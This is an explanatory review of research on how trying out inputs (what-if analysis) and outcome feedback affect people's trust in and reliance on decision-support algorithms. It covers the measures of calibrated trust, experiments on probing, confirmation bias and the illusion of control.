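# How trial and error and feedback shape trust in decision-support algorithms

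## What is calibrated trust, and how is it measured?

A decision-support algorithm is a program that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the final decision to them. For example, general practitioners in Britain have a calculator in their surgery software that estimates the chance that a patient has cancer from the patient's symptoms and risk factors. Parole boards, lenders and sales managers use other such algorithms. Users must decide how far to trust the advice, and they can learn this from experience in two ways. They can change the inputs and see how the output changes, which is called probing (or what-if analysis, when the program is a planning model and the inputs are possible decisions). They can also keep using the algorithm and see how its advice turns out, which researchers call outcome feedback. Since the 1990s, researchers have run experiments on how each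 affects people's confidence and decisions. Interpreting the results requires knowing what trust means here and how much of it an experimenter can observe.

Researchers in this field distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides reliance because nobody can fully understand a complex machine in every situation. But the two can differ, as when an employee has to use a program they distrust. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) lists earlier experiments in which people's stated opinion of a machine poorly predicted how they used it.

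More trust in an algorithm is progress only if the algorithm deserves it. Lee and See used "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do. In a single decision, these become overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting right advice). Both can have grave consequences. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) cites the operators of a Patriot missile system who trusted its targeting and shot down a friendly Royal Air Force jet. It also cites an estimate that US judges could have cut pre-trial detention by 41.9%, with no rise in crime, if they had agreed with an algorithm about which defendants would fail to appear in court.

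When an algorithm is much more accurate than its users, an experiment can easily make increased trust look like a success, because anything that leads people to follow the algorithm more often will improve their scores. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) cites a study by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the algorithm was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Each extra piece of information about the algorithm made people accept its advice more often and score better, but it also made them accept wrong advice more often.

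Researchers study underreliance under the name algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm that performs better than the available human judgment. *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making* (2020) covers 61 articles going back to 1950, though most current work starts from Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, in which people watched an algorithm make mistakes. The opposite tendency is algorithm appreciation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites Logg's finding that people who know nothing about the quality of predictions follow them more when they seem to come from an algorithm than from a human.

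### Right on average and right case by case

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how good the algorithm is. Cancro and colleagues trace the idea to Muir, who wrote in 1987 that people supervising a machine must learn to match their trust to its trustworthiness and use it accordingly. This leaves open whether trust should match the algorithm's quality on average or in each case.

Suppose an algorithm gives the right answer in 80 of 100 yes/no cases. Ana and Ben each follow its advice 80 times and give the opposite answer the other 20 times. The 80 answers Ana follows are the 80 right ones. Ben picks at random which 80 to follow, so on average he accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Carl follows the advice every time.

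| | Right advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Carl | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

An experimenter who only counted how often people followed the advice would find Ana and Ben equally well calibrated, because both follow 80% of the advice from an algorithm that is 80% accurate. Yet Ben makes fewer correct decisions than Carl, who follows all the advice without thinking about it. If the algorithm is right with probability *p* and a user follows it at random with probability *f*, the user's expected share of correct decisions is *pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). With *p* at 0.8, this comes to 0.2 + 0.6*f*, which is highest when *f* = 1. A user who cannot tell good advice from bad therefore does best by following all of it, rather than by matching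 the rate of following to the algorithm's accuracy.

An algorithm's average accuracy can help a user choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, but it is little help in deciding when to overrule the algorithm. Cancro and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that scored 99% in testing. The user still does not know whether the current case is the one in a hundred that the algorithm gets wrong, or whether it resembles the cases in the test.

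Ben's problem turns up in real data. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, worked out how to split a user's lost score into two parts. They define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always picks the best cases for it. Whatever the person loses against that ideal is "discrimination loss", the cost of following on the wrong cases. What the ideal decision-maker loses by having to follow that often, and not at the best rate, is "reliance loss". As a floor, they use the score from always going with the AI or always going with the human, whichever is better. (In the example above the floor is Carl's 80, and Ben falls through it.)

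Guo and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had given people AI help with questions from the US law school admission test and suspected that explanations made them rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all the loss was discrimination loss, which came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The benchmark in this calculation assumes almost complete knowledge of the questions in the data, which makes discrimination loss look about as large as it could, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a benchmark that assumes less.

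One objection to the idea of calibrated trust is that somebody has to know the right answer. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, imagine a hiker in fog who asks an AI tool for a route. The tool correctly recommends the shorter path, but the path has no shelter, and when a storm breaks the hiker slips and is hurt. It is unclear whether the hiker's trust was well calibrated, because the tool was right about length but length turned out not to be what mattered. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems but reject it as a general standard. That seems right. The concept still works for a cancer diagnosis or a sales forecast, where the right answer eventually becomes known, but it is doubtful for advice on how to live.

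### The judge-adviser experiment

Most measures of reliance come from one experimental design, which psychologists developed to study how people take advice from each other. The participant (the "judge") gives a first answer, sees the advice, and gives a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version with yes/no predictions. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to identify the features the AI had highlighted to show that they had read the explanation. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

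When the answers are numbers, the experimenter can also measure how far the person moved. The usual index is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of someone who guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, is advised that it covers 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The person has moved 50 of the 100 km toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully.

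People usually move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 129 datasets and found average shifts of 32% towards advisers whose description suggested low quality, 37% for neutral descriptions and 48% for high quality. Researchers often interpret anything under 50% as underusing advice, because the average of two equally good, independent estimates tends to beat either one. But an algorithm may be far more or less accurate than its user, so experimenters cannot tell from the index alone whether someone moved too little. They also need to know how accurate both were.

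The average weight people give to advice can also be misleading, so it is better to look at the whole distribution. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022) asked 157 British general practitioners to estimate the cancer risk of hypothetical patients before and after seeing a validated algorithm's estimate. The mean weight was 0.54, but only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The doctors kept their original estimate in 29.0% of responses and adopted the algorithm's in 27.2%. Love and colleagues note that a mean of 0.3 could come from somebody who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it the other 30%. In their own experiment, however, in which 89 people judged the mix of two colours in a display over many trials, simple averaging described most people best.

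The formula divides by zero if the first estimate equals the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) points out, and Pálfi and colleagues had to leave out 7% of their responses for this reason. A small difference between the first estimate and the advice can also inflate the weight, so a person who starts at 400 km, hears 402 and ends at 410 gets a weight of 5. Researchers commonly reset weights above 1 to 1 and negative weights to 0, which removes extreme values but hides the cases where somebody overshot the advice or moved away from it.

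### Agreement, switching, delegation and questionnaires

For yes/no decisions, the simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the algorithm's. It overstates reliance, sometimes by a lot. Suppose a person never looks at the advice, and both the person and the algorithm are right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. They will still agree in 68 cases out of 100, because both will be right in 64 and both wrong in 4. Measuring how close a final estimate is to the advice has the same fault, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain, because the person may have moved a long way toward the advice or may have been close to it already.

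The switch fraction deals with this by looking only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the algorithm's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of those cases in which the person switched to the algorithm's answer. It doesn't measure whether switching was wise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, describes a pair of measures that do. The first is how often the person switched when they were initially wrong and the algorithm was right. The second is how often the person kept their answer when they were right and the algorithm was wrong. Ana would score perfectly on both. These are probably the best measures of case-by-case calibration in yes/no tasks, though they ignore every case in which the person and the algorithm agreed from the start, including those where both were wrong.

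These measures also require people to give an answer before they see the advice, which may change how they treat it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices before showing them a model. Those who could see how the model worked corrected its large errors better than people had in two earlier experiments that didn't ask for a first estimate. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 asked for a first answer, but a busy professional may well see the advice first.

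Another way to measure trust is to see whether people will hand a decision over to the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Half saw the AI's prediction. The rest had to decide whether to delegate without seeing it, which the researchers regard as a stricter test of trust because people can't accept an answer just because it looks plausible. But delegation is all or nothing, and it depends on self-confidence as well as trust, so people who think poorly of the algorithm will still delegate if they think even less of their own ability.

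Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people directly about their trust. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on weather hazards in aviation, used twelve items, including five about distrust that were reverse-scored before averaging. Mean trust rose from 4.02 at the baseline level of support to 4.57 at the moderate level, but was almost the same, at 4.58, at the high level, where the tool was even more accurate. Judging which of these scores was appropriate requires a separate record of how well the tool performed. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* likewise acknowledges that its survey measured people's judgment that their trust was well calibrated, rather than calibration itself. A single overall score also can't show whether somebody trusts the algorithm on some cases and not on others.

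### Knowing what an algorithm will do and knowing whether it is right

Any of these measures can go up or down after a period of trial and error, and the change may reflect what people know about the algorithm's likely output or about whether that output is correct. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the two separately. In their first experiment, 1,250 people priced New York apartments, most of them with the help of a statistical model. Participants guessed the model's price for an apartment before seeing it. After seeing it, they rated how confident they were that it was correct and gave their own estimate. People who had a simple model with two inputs and a visible formula guessed its output better than people with a more complex or hidden model. However, they did not follow it significantly more closely than people with a hidden model of eight inputs, even though following it would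 have improved their scores.

The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected that price less than people who could not. The researchers suspected information overload, and in a later experiment the difference nearly disappeared when they added a note flagging the apartment as unusual. So there is no reason to think that understanding a model is harmful in itself, but seeing the formula did not help people notice when the model was wrong.

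The same distinction separates probing from outcome feedback. By probing, a user learns what advice the algorithm will give for a given input. Cancro and colleagues call this kind of information "sensitivity" and give the example of a risk tool that would have classed a 26-year-old defendant as unlikely to reoffend had she been 29. The user learns that changing her age would change the output, but not whether 26-year-olds like her do reoffend. Outcome feedback shows how often the advice was right, which the same survey calls "historic performance". A user who knows only that 87% of the advice was correct can't tell what the algorithm would output if the defendant were three years older.

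Users can sometimes detect a model's errors by drawing on their own knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows about apartments and discovers that a model values a bathroom at $350,000 can guess where it will fail. Similarly, if changing a detail about a defendant that plainly should not matter flips a yes to a no, one of the two answers must be wrong. A user without this knowledge can test the model at length without gaining any evidence about its accuracy. That user may still become more confident, which psychologists would describe as an illusion of control, an expectation of success higher than the facts warrant.

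## Does trying out inputs teach users how an algorithm behaves?

How well users learn to predict an algorithm by trying out inputs depends on how the algorithm combines those inputs and which changes the users think to try.

### Changing one input at a time

A user who probes a model usually starts from a real case, changes one input and compares the new output with the old one. After a few changes, the user guesses a rule and can then test it by predicting the model's output for a new case before seeing that output.

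Suppose a lender's program scores applicants on annual income, *x*, in thousands of dollars, and years in their current job, *y*. It recommends a loan when the score reaches 60. The loan officer can't see the formula, which is:

score = *x* + 2*y*

Dana earns $40,000 and has five years in her job, so she scores 50 and the program rejects her. The officer changes her income to $45,000 in the program, which still rejects her. At $50,000 it approves her. The officer then resets her income to $40,000 and changes her years in the job instead. The program rejects her at nine years and approves her at ten. So five more years in the job seem to count as much as $10,000 more income, or $2,000 per year. If that is right, somebody with $30,000 and 15 years should just qualify. The officer enters those numbers and the program approves.

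Now suppose that the lender uses a different formula:

score = 40 + *y*(*x* − 30)/5

In this program, income and years in the job interact, so each year adds more points at higher incomes and none at $30,000. But for anyone with Dana's five years, the formula reduces to *x* + 10, and for anyone with her income, it reduces to 40 + 2*y*. The first formula gives the same results in both cases. An officer who starts from Dana's application and changes only her income or only her years in the job will therefore never find a difference between the two programs, no matter how many values they try.

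| Income | Years in job | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 5 | 50, reject | 50, reject |
| $50,000 | 5 | 60, approve | 60, approve |
| $40,000 | 10 | 60, approve | 60, approve |
| $50,000 | 10 | 70, approve | 80, approve |
| $45,000 | 7 | 59, reject | 61, approve |
| $30,000 | 15 | 60, approve | 40, reject |

To find an interaction, the officer has to change both inputs together and compare the result with the effects of the two separate changes. Raising Dana's income from $40,000 to $50,000 adds 10 points, and so does raising her years from five to ten. Without an interaction, making both changes should add 20 points. It does in the first program, where her score rises from 50 to 70, but in the second it adds 30.

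The cut-off makes this harder if the program shows only its recommendation. Both programs approve an applicant with $50,000 and ten years, so the officer couldn't use that test to tell them apart. An officer who tried incomes of $42,000, $45,000 and $48,000 for Dana would see three rejections and might decide that income doesn't matter. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with *n* inputs has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the lender's program, with two inputs, has 1 pair, while a model with 15 inputs has 105.

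### Better understanding of an admissions algorithm, but no more trust

People can nevertheless learn a good deal by trying out inputs when the model is simple. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) built a program that sorted applicants to a master's course into four categories, from strong reject to strong accept, using 15 attributes such as test scores and grades. They recruited 202 people online, kept the 199 who passed an attention check, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Two groups could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update. Two others saw static displays. Within each pair, one group also saw a bar chart of how the weighted attributes added up, and the other was not shown how the model worked. The fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

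Everyone then took a 12-question quiz on what the algorithm would do. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, and might answer correctly from common sense alone, so the researchers hid the names of some attributes. They asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70. The group averages below are calculated from their regression results.

| Group | Quiz score (out of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
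|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Static, model hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Static, model shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, model hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Interactive, model shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues estimated that people who could interact with the algorithm gave about two more correct answers and took 4.75 minutes longer. Comparing each interactive group with its static counterpart gives slightly smaller differences of 1.5 to 1.8 correct answers and a little over four minutes. Participants could take as long as they liked, so some of the benefit may come from the extra time they spent studying the algorithm. Even so, people who probed a hidden model scored about one question higher than people who saw how the model worked but couldn't probe it.

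The groups did not differ significantly in trust, although their scores on the comprehension quiz ranged from 4.6 to 7.5. In written answers, some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making the final decision, or that an algorithm would miss exceptional cases. One pointed out that they could plead their case to an admissions officer but not to a program. Trying out more inputs would not answer these objections. Participants also did not learn whether the algorithm, which was trained on decisions supplied by two of the researchers, admitted the right students. It therefore seems reasonable that understanding it better did not increase their trust.

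The algorithm was also about as easy to probe as one with 15 inputs can be. Like the first of the two loan programs, it added up weighted attributes, so users had no interactions between attributes to detect.

Users find it much harder to learn how an algorithm behaves when the inputs are text. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested this with classifiers that label hotel reviews as genuine or fake. Participants guessed how the classifier would label a review, then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the classifier's confidence, which updated as they typed. They practised on 20 reviews and took a test on 10 others. In the test, participants who received no explanations correctly guessed the label given by a simple word-based classifier 53.1% of the time and the label given by BERT, a neural language model, 57.1% of the time, compared with about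 50% for random guessing.

Everyone in this experiment could edit the reviews, so it can't show how much worse people would have done without probing, but it does show that 90 minutes with free access to a model can leave people almost unable to predict it. They could still learn something narrower. Participants who had seen the simple classifier's word weights during practice lowered its confidence in the test by an average of 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. As Arora and colleagues suggest, a person may learn that a few words matter without learning how the model combines them with the rest of a review.

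### Feeling helped without deciding better

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) ran the largest test of whether trying out inputs improves decisions, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. They used three tasks, with 1,296 people in each. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pre-trial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

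Some participants could change the inputs and see how the prediction changed. They either adjusted a defendant's details on a console with sliders and menus or deleted words from a biography. The console also displayed the weight of each feature, so the experiment tested a combination of tools, not just the effect of changing inputs. Other participants saw a static display of the prediction with the important features in colour. Some groups had this help only while practising, and others also had it while making the 20 predictions that counted. A control group had no help.

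Liu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on unfamiliar cases. They trained the pre-trial model only on defendants aged 25 or over, then included younger defendants in the test. For the older defendants, the model was right 68.4% of the time and unaided people 60.9%. For the younger ones, the model was right 55.0% of the time and unaided people 55.9%. This should have given people a good opportunity to use the console to find out where the model's rules stopped working well.

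In all three tasks, people with the console were no more accurate than people with the static display, on familiar or unfamiliar cases. They also accepted wrong advice about as often. In the pre-trial task, the group that had the console throughout accepted the most wrong advice of any group, though not significantly more than the static group. Yet in both tasks about defendants, people with the console were more likely to call the assistance useful. In the biography task, there was no significant difference. The median participant with a console took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

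An exploratory analysis suggests one reason for the lack of improvement. The researchers asked participants which three features had most influenced their predictions. In the pre-trial task, people who had used the console named age and type of offence more often than the others, and prior convictions less often, although prior convictions were among the three features most strongly correlated with the outcome. In the reoffending task, console users named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suspect that the console reinforced existing biases, but they acknowledge that race was correlated with the outcome in that dataset. Alternatively, people may attach more importance to features they have just adjusted on screen.

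In a pilot study, fifteen people thought aloud while doing the tasks. Those with the console either left it alone or played with it at great length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." In response, the team added reminders to use the console and a video with a worked example before the main experiment. That experiment's disappointing results are therefore hard to attribute to a lack of instructions.

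### Experiments since 2024

Research on probing tools lags behind their development. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) is a typical example. It presents a program that lets lay users change the features of a case and explore the resulting decisions, but it demonstrates the program only on standard datasets and leaves user studies for later. Most of the newer experiments with people are small or test something other than probing.

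Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust*, showed 47 intensive-care doctors in Israel a simulated system for predicting bloodstream infections. They randomly assigned the doctors to a more or less interactive version, and this affected neither the doctors' trust ratings nor how often they agreed with the predictions. With only 15 or 16 doctors in each group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Doctors who rated the system as more interactive also reported more trust in it, but this is only a correlation, and doctors who liked the system may simply have given it high marks for everything. The interactive version required doctors to type in the patient's current measurements before they could see the rest of the information, which is quite different from trying out inputs to learn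 how the system behaves. Katzburg and colleagues concede that doctors may have found this step dull or redundant.

*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) compared an interactive what-if tool with other explanations of a loan algorithm. Average trust was 4.22 out of 5 with the tool and 2.98 with no explanation. However, the experiment had only 15 participants across four conditions, so one person's high ratings could have raised a condition's average considerably. It is much too small to outweigh the flat trust scores among Cheng and colleagues' 199 participants.

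In a more unusual study, *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used a tool to probe the inside of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The tool splits the model's internal activity into components that respond to recognisable things, such as writing or women. Users can turn a component down to nothing or up to double its strength and see how the prediction changes. The participants investigated two faults. Words pasted onto a picture misled the model about what the picture showed, and swapping a man for a woman made the model predict a lower-status job.

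All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks. Before they could alter anything, two expressed strong trust in the tool's explanations because they looked plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their own tests. That is a better basis, because a plausible explanation can be false. But the study had no control group, and everyone inspected the explanations before altering the components, so practice may account for some of the change. The faults were also easy to spot. One participant corrected the first fault in four attempts without working out what was wrong, so a successful fix is weak evidence that somebody understands the model.

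### Does understanding improve reliance?

If trying out inputs helps people make decisions, the obvious explanation is that they learn how the algorithm behaves and use this knowledge to choose which advice to follow. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people learned how the algorithm behaves, but didn't ask anyone to make admissions decisions with its help. Liu and colleagues tested decisions, but not whether participants could predict what the model would do. So neither experiment shows whether the people who understood the algorithm best also used it best.

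Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, though with ready-made counterfactuals instead of probing. A counterfactual explanation shows the user what change in the inputs would have produced a different output, so it resembles the result of a successful probe. The researchers asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Each group saw either no explanation, the importance of each feature, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges of values.

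People who saw ranges estimated prices more accurately than people with no explanation when they could see the AI's prediction. In a later round, they also let the AI decide more often. But when Röber and colleagues asked participants to predict the AI's price for a new house, no group did significantly better than any other. The extra reliance probably helped on average, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves, but this doesn't show that they had learned when to rely on the AI. The advantage over no explanation also disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features of a house.

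People can understand an algorithm better and still rely on it too much. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested five tools for examining a loan algorithm, including a what-if tool for changing an applicant's details and seeing the new prediction. The study compared a dashboard of these tools with a chat interface to them, using 306 participants. The chat interface produced somewhat better understanding and more trust, but users of both followed wrong advice too often, and a version of the chat that ran on a large language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Since the what-if tool was one of five, its separate effect is unknown.

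Some evidence suggests that understanding an algorithm affects what people do. *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems* (Schaffer, 2016) reports several experiments in which users received explanations of complex algorithms or control over their settings. Explanations changed how closely people followed the advice, partly by giving them more correct beliefs about the system. But explanations and control also led people to form false beliefs about the data, even as their trust and their use of the advice increased.

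Even a user who knows how an algorithm behaves may misjudge whether that behaviour makes sense. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, the model treated a violent offence as a sign that a defendant would keep to the terms of release, and one participant thought it should do the opposite. The researchers suggest that the pattern could be real, because people facing serious consequences may restrain themselves. A participant who understood the model perfectly but trusted the wrong intuition would use that understanding to reject good advice. None of these experiments properly tested whether experts, whose intuitions should be better, gain more from probing than novices.

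### Do users run the tests that could prove them wrong?

What users learn may also be unreliable because they may try only a few cases, mostly ones that fit what they already believe. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes confirmation bias as a largely unintentional tendency that affects how people search for evidence, interpret it and remember it. Bias in any of these could distort what users learn from trying out inputs, but the search is left entirely to them because they choose which inputs to try.

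*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) distinguishes confirmation bias, in which people protect a belief they already hold, from what Klayman and Ha called the positive test strategy, in which people test a guess by trying cases they expect to fit it. People can use this strategy without being attached to the guess, and it sometimes works well. Suppose the loan officer guesses that the first program approves everyone with ten years in their job. Testing people with ten years will soon turn up someone who earns $30,000, and the program's rejection of that person disproves the guess.

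The strategy goes wrong when the guess is too narrow. Suppose the officer guesses instead that the program approves only applicants who earn at least $50,000. Trying incomes of $55,000, $60,000 and $70,000 will get an approval every time. The officer could run a hundred such tests and become quite sure of a false rule. To discover the mistake, the officer needs to test an applicant who would be rejected under the guessed rule but whom the program approves, such as one who earns $45,000 and has ten years in the job.

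Most of the evidence that users test few cases, or test them selectively, comes from studies of something else. Some of Liu and colleagues' pilot participants hardly touched the console unless prompted, and one stopped using it after the first few examples gave them an idea of the model's decision boundaries. In Labarta and colleagues' study, seven of the eight participants tried to fix a prediction by suppressing a component they suspected, and only two tried strengthening a component that supported the right answer. The interface may have encouraged this, because it ranked components by how much they contributed to the current, incorrect prediction. Participants in Arora and colleagues' experiment made over 40% of their edits to words that the interface had highlighted. So a tool's design, as well as users' own guesses, can influence what they test.

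There is clearer evidence of bias in how people interpret information from an algorithm. *HIVE* (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers. Participants tended to believe a prediction was correct once they had seen an explanation, even when the prediction was wrong, though they were somewhat more confident in correct predictions. A recommendation can also change how much evidence people ask for. In an experiment with 290 people, Benk and Miller's *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an interface built around the AI's recommendation with one built around hypotheses. Performance was the same, but people settled for less evidence when the interface was built around the recommendation, and experts were as affected as novices. If this carries over to trying out inputs, users who see the algorithm's answer first may stop testing too early. But the evidence is indirect, because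 participants in these two experiments were not choosing inputs to try.

Some findings count against the objection. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study did learn from probing, so at least some of the inputs they tried must have been informative. In Labarta and colleagues' study, five of the eight participants volunteered doubts about whether their tests had shown what caused the prediction, and three warned that correcting a single image doesn't prove that the correction works in general. These participants were specialists, though, and one already had experience with the technique, so a loan officer or a doctor may be less wary.

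The bias also seems partly correctable. The 2018 review cites an experiment in which the share of people who showed myside bias, a close relative of confirmation bias, fell from 50% to 27.5% when researchers told them to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis. A probing tool could similarly ask users to write down their guess and then try at least one case where the guess predicts a different answer.

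## Does trying things out make users too confident?

People who spend a long time trying out a tool may come to expect better results from it, even if they have learned nothing that would improve their decisions. Psychologists first studied this kind of unfounded confidence among people playing games of chance.

### The illusion of control

Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, describes a classic experiment that the psychologist Ellen Langer published in 1975. People were willing to bet more on a card game when they could pick a card blindly from the deck than when somebody dealt them the top card, even though picking the card didn't change the odds. Langer called this an illusion of control and explained it as a habit carried over from tasks that need skill, where people who take a more active part usually do have more control over the result.

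What-if analysis may encourage the same mistake. Davis, Kotteman and colleagues (1996) point out in *Overconfidence in What-if Analysis* that typing decisions and assumptions into a model makes people more active than deciding unaided would. A planner who tries 20 production plans controls which plans the model evaluates, but the factory's costs also depend on how much customers order, which the planner can't change by entering numbers in a spreadsheet.

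Some of the extra confidence may be justified, because trying 20 plans might turn up a better one. To find out whether any of it is unjustified, an experimenter has to measure both how well people think they did and how well they actually did.

Solomon cites experiments by Gino and colleagues (2011) that varied how much people's choices influenced an outcome, from not at all to completely. People overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot. If the same is true of decision aids, users should be most overconfident when the outcome depends mainly on things outside the model.

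### Planning production with a what-if tool

In a production-scheduling experiment published in 1991, what-if analysis improved performance for about half the participants and made it worse for the rest. Yet all but one of them believed it had helped. These mistaken beliefs persisted even after feedback showed people they had done worse with the tool.

So about half of the participants misjudged their own performance. One of them could fairly blame the worse results on bad luck, since a single comparison proves little, but that would justify only doubt about whether the tool made any difference, not a belief that it had helped.

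*User Perceptions of Decision Support Effectiveness* (Davis and Kottemann, 1994) and a related production-scheduling study from the same year reported a similar illusion. According to a summary of both by Davis, Kottemann and colleagues, what-if analysis had no significant effect on the quality of people's decisions, but people rated it as significantly more effective than deciding unaided. Participants also took significantly longer when they used it.

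Davis and Kottemann also offered people advice from a simple but powerful decision rule. People saw no significant difference in effectiveness between the rule and what-if analysis.

Davis, Kotteman and colleagues argue that people who overrate what-if analysis are likely to use it in place of better tools. But people's opinions of a what-if tool and a rule can't show that having the tool causes them to neglect the rule. They might ignore the rule anyway, because they dislike handing their decisions to a formula or don't see why it works. Testing this would require comparing people who had both with people who had only the rule. If those with only the rule followed it more often, the what-if tool would be a likely cause of the neglect. The comparisons with unaided decisions are better evidence of an illusion, because they measure both what people believed about the tool and how well they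 did with it.

### Typing in the numbers or imagining success

Even if what-if analysis does make people overconfident, it isn't clear which part of it is responsible. Davis, Kotteman and colleagues suggested two possibilities. One is active involvement, as in Langer's card game. The other is that users see the predicted results of many plans, some of them good, which makes success easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it.

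The person who types in a plan usually also sees the result, so the effects of typing and seeing can't be told apart. Davis, Kotteman and colleagues proposed an experiment to separate them. Everyone would see a basic plan with its predicted outcome, followed by the inputs for ten other plans. Half the participants would type these inputs into the model and half would only read them. Only some people in each half would see the predicted results. If typing causes the overconfidence, people who typed should be more confident even if they never saw a result. If imagining success causes it, people who saw the results should be more confident even if they typed nothing.

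The 1996 paper describes the plan for this experiment but reports no results, which would matter to designers. If typing makes users too confident, the program could run a standard set of plans by itself. That wouldn't help if the cause is seeing good outcomes, and the program might then do better to show users how each plan could fail.

There is some evidence that involvement can contribute to overconfidence. In a laboratory experiment with a decision-support system, Kahai, Solieri and Felo (1998, *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*) found that people had unduly high expectations of success when they took an active part in building the model and entering the data. Familiarity with the situation and with running the model had the same effect, as did a description of the problem that steered people towards the correct option. But people with higher expectations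 decided no better or worse than the others.

The illusion may still be harmful. Kahai and colleagues also found that people with higher expectations were less keen to think further before making their final decision, and more inclined to refine the model they already had than to create another. That is sensible if the model is basically sound, but if it leaves out something important, they may spend their time refining a model they should replace.

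Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their participants found an interactive console more useful than a static display in two tasks but made no better predictions with it. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they expected to succeed, so the result is only weak support for an illusion of control.

### When what-if analysis helps

What-if analysis has helped people in some studies. Davis, Kottemann and colleagues report that many studies of decision-support systems found no effect on performance, while some found an improvement and others a decline. Solomon cites a 2009 paper by Kottemann and colleagues for the view that what-if analysis can improve decisions under favourable conditions. In a later planning study, what-if analysis improved performance but could also reduce people's awareness of the situation.

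The reliability of the model's assumptions is probably one important factor in whether trying things out makes users too confident. Suppose a factory's customers will order either 100 or 200 units next month, with equal probability. The factory pays $1 to store each unsold unit and loses $4 for each unit it fails to supply. The planner enters the average demand, 150 units, and tries three levels of production.

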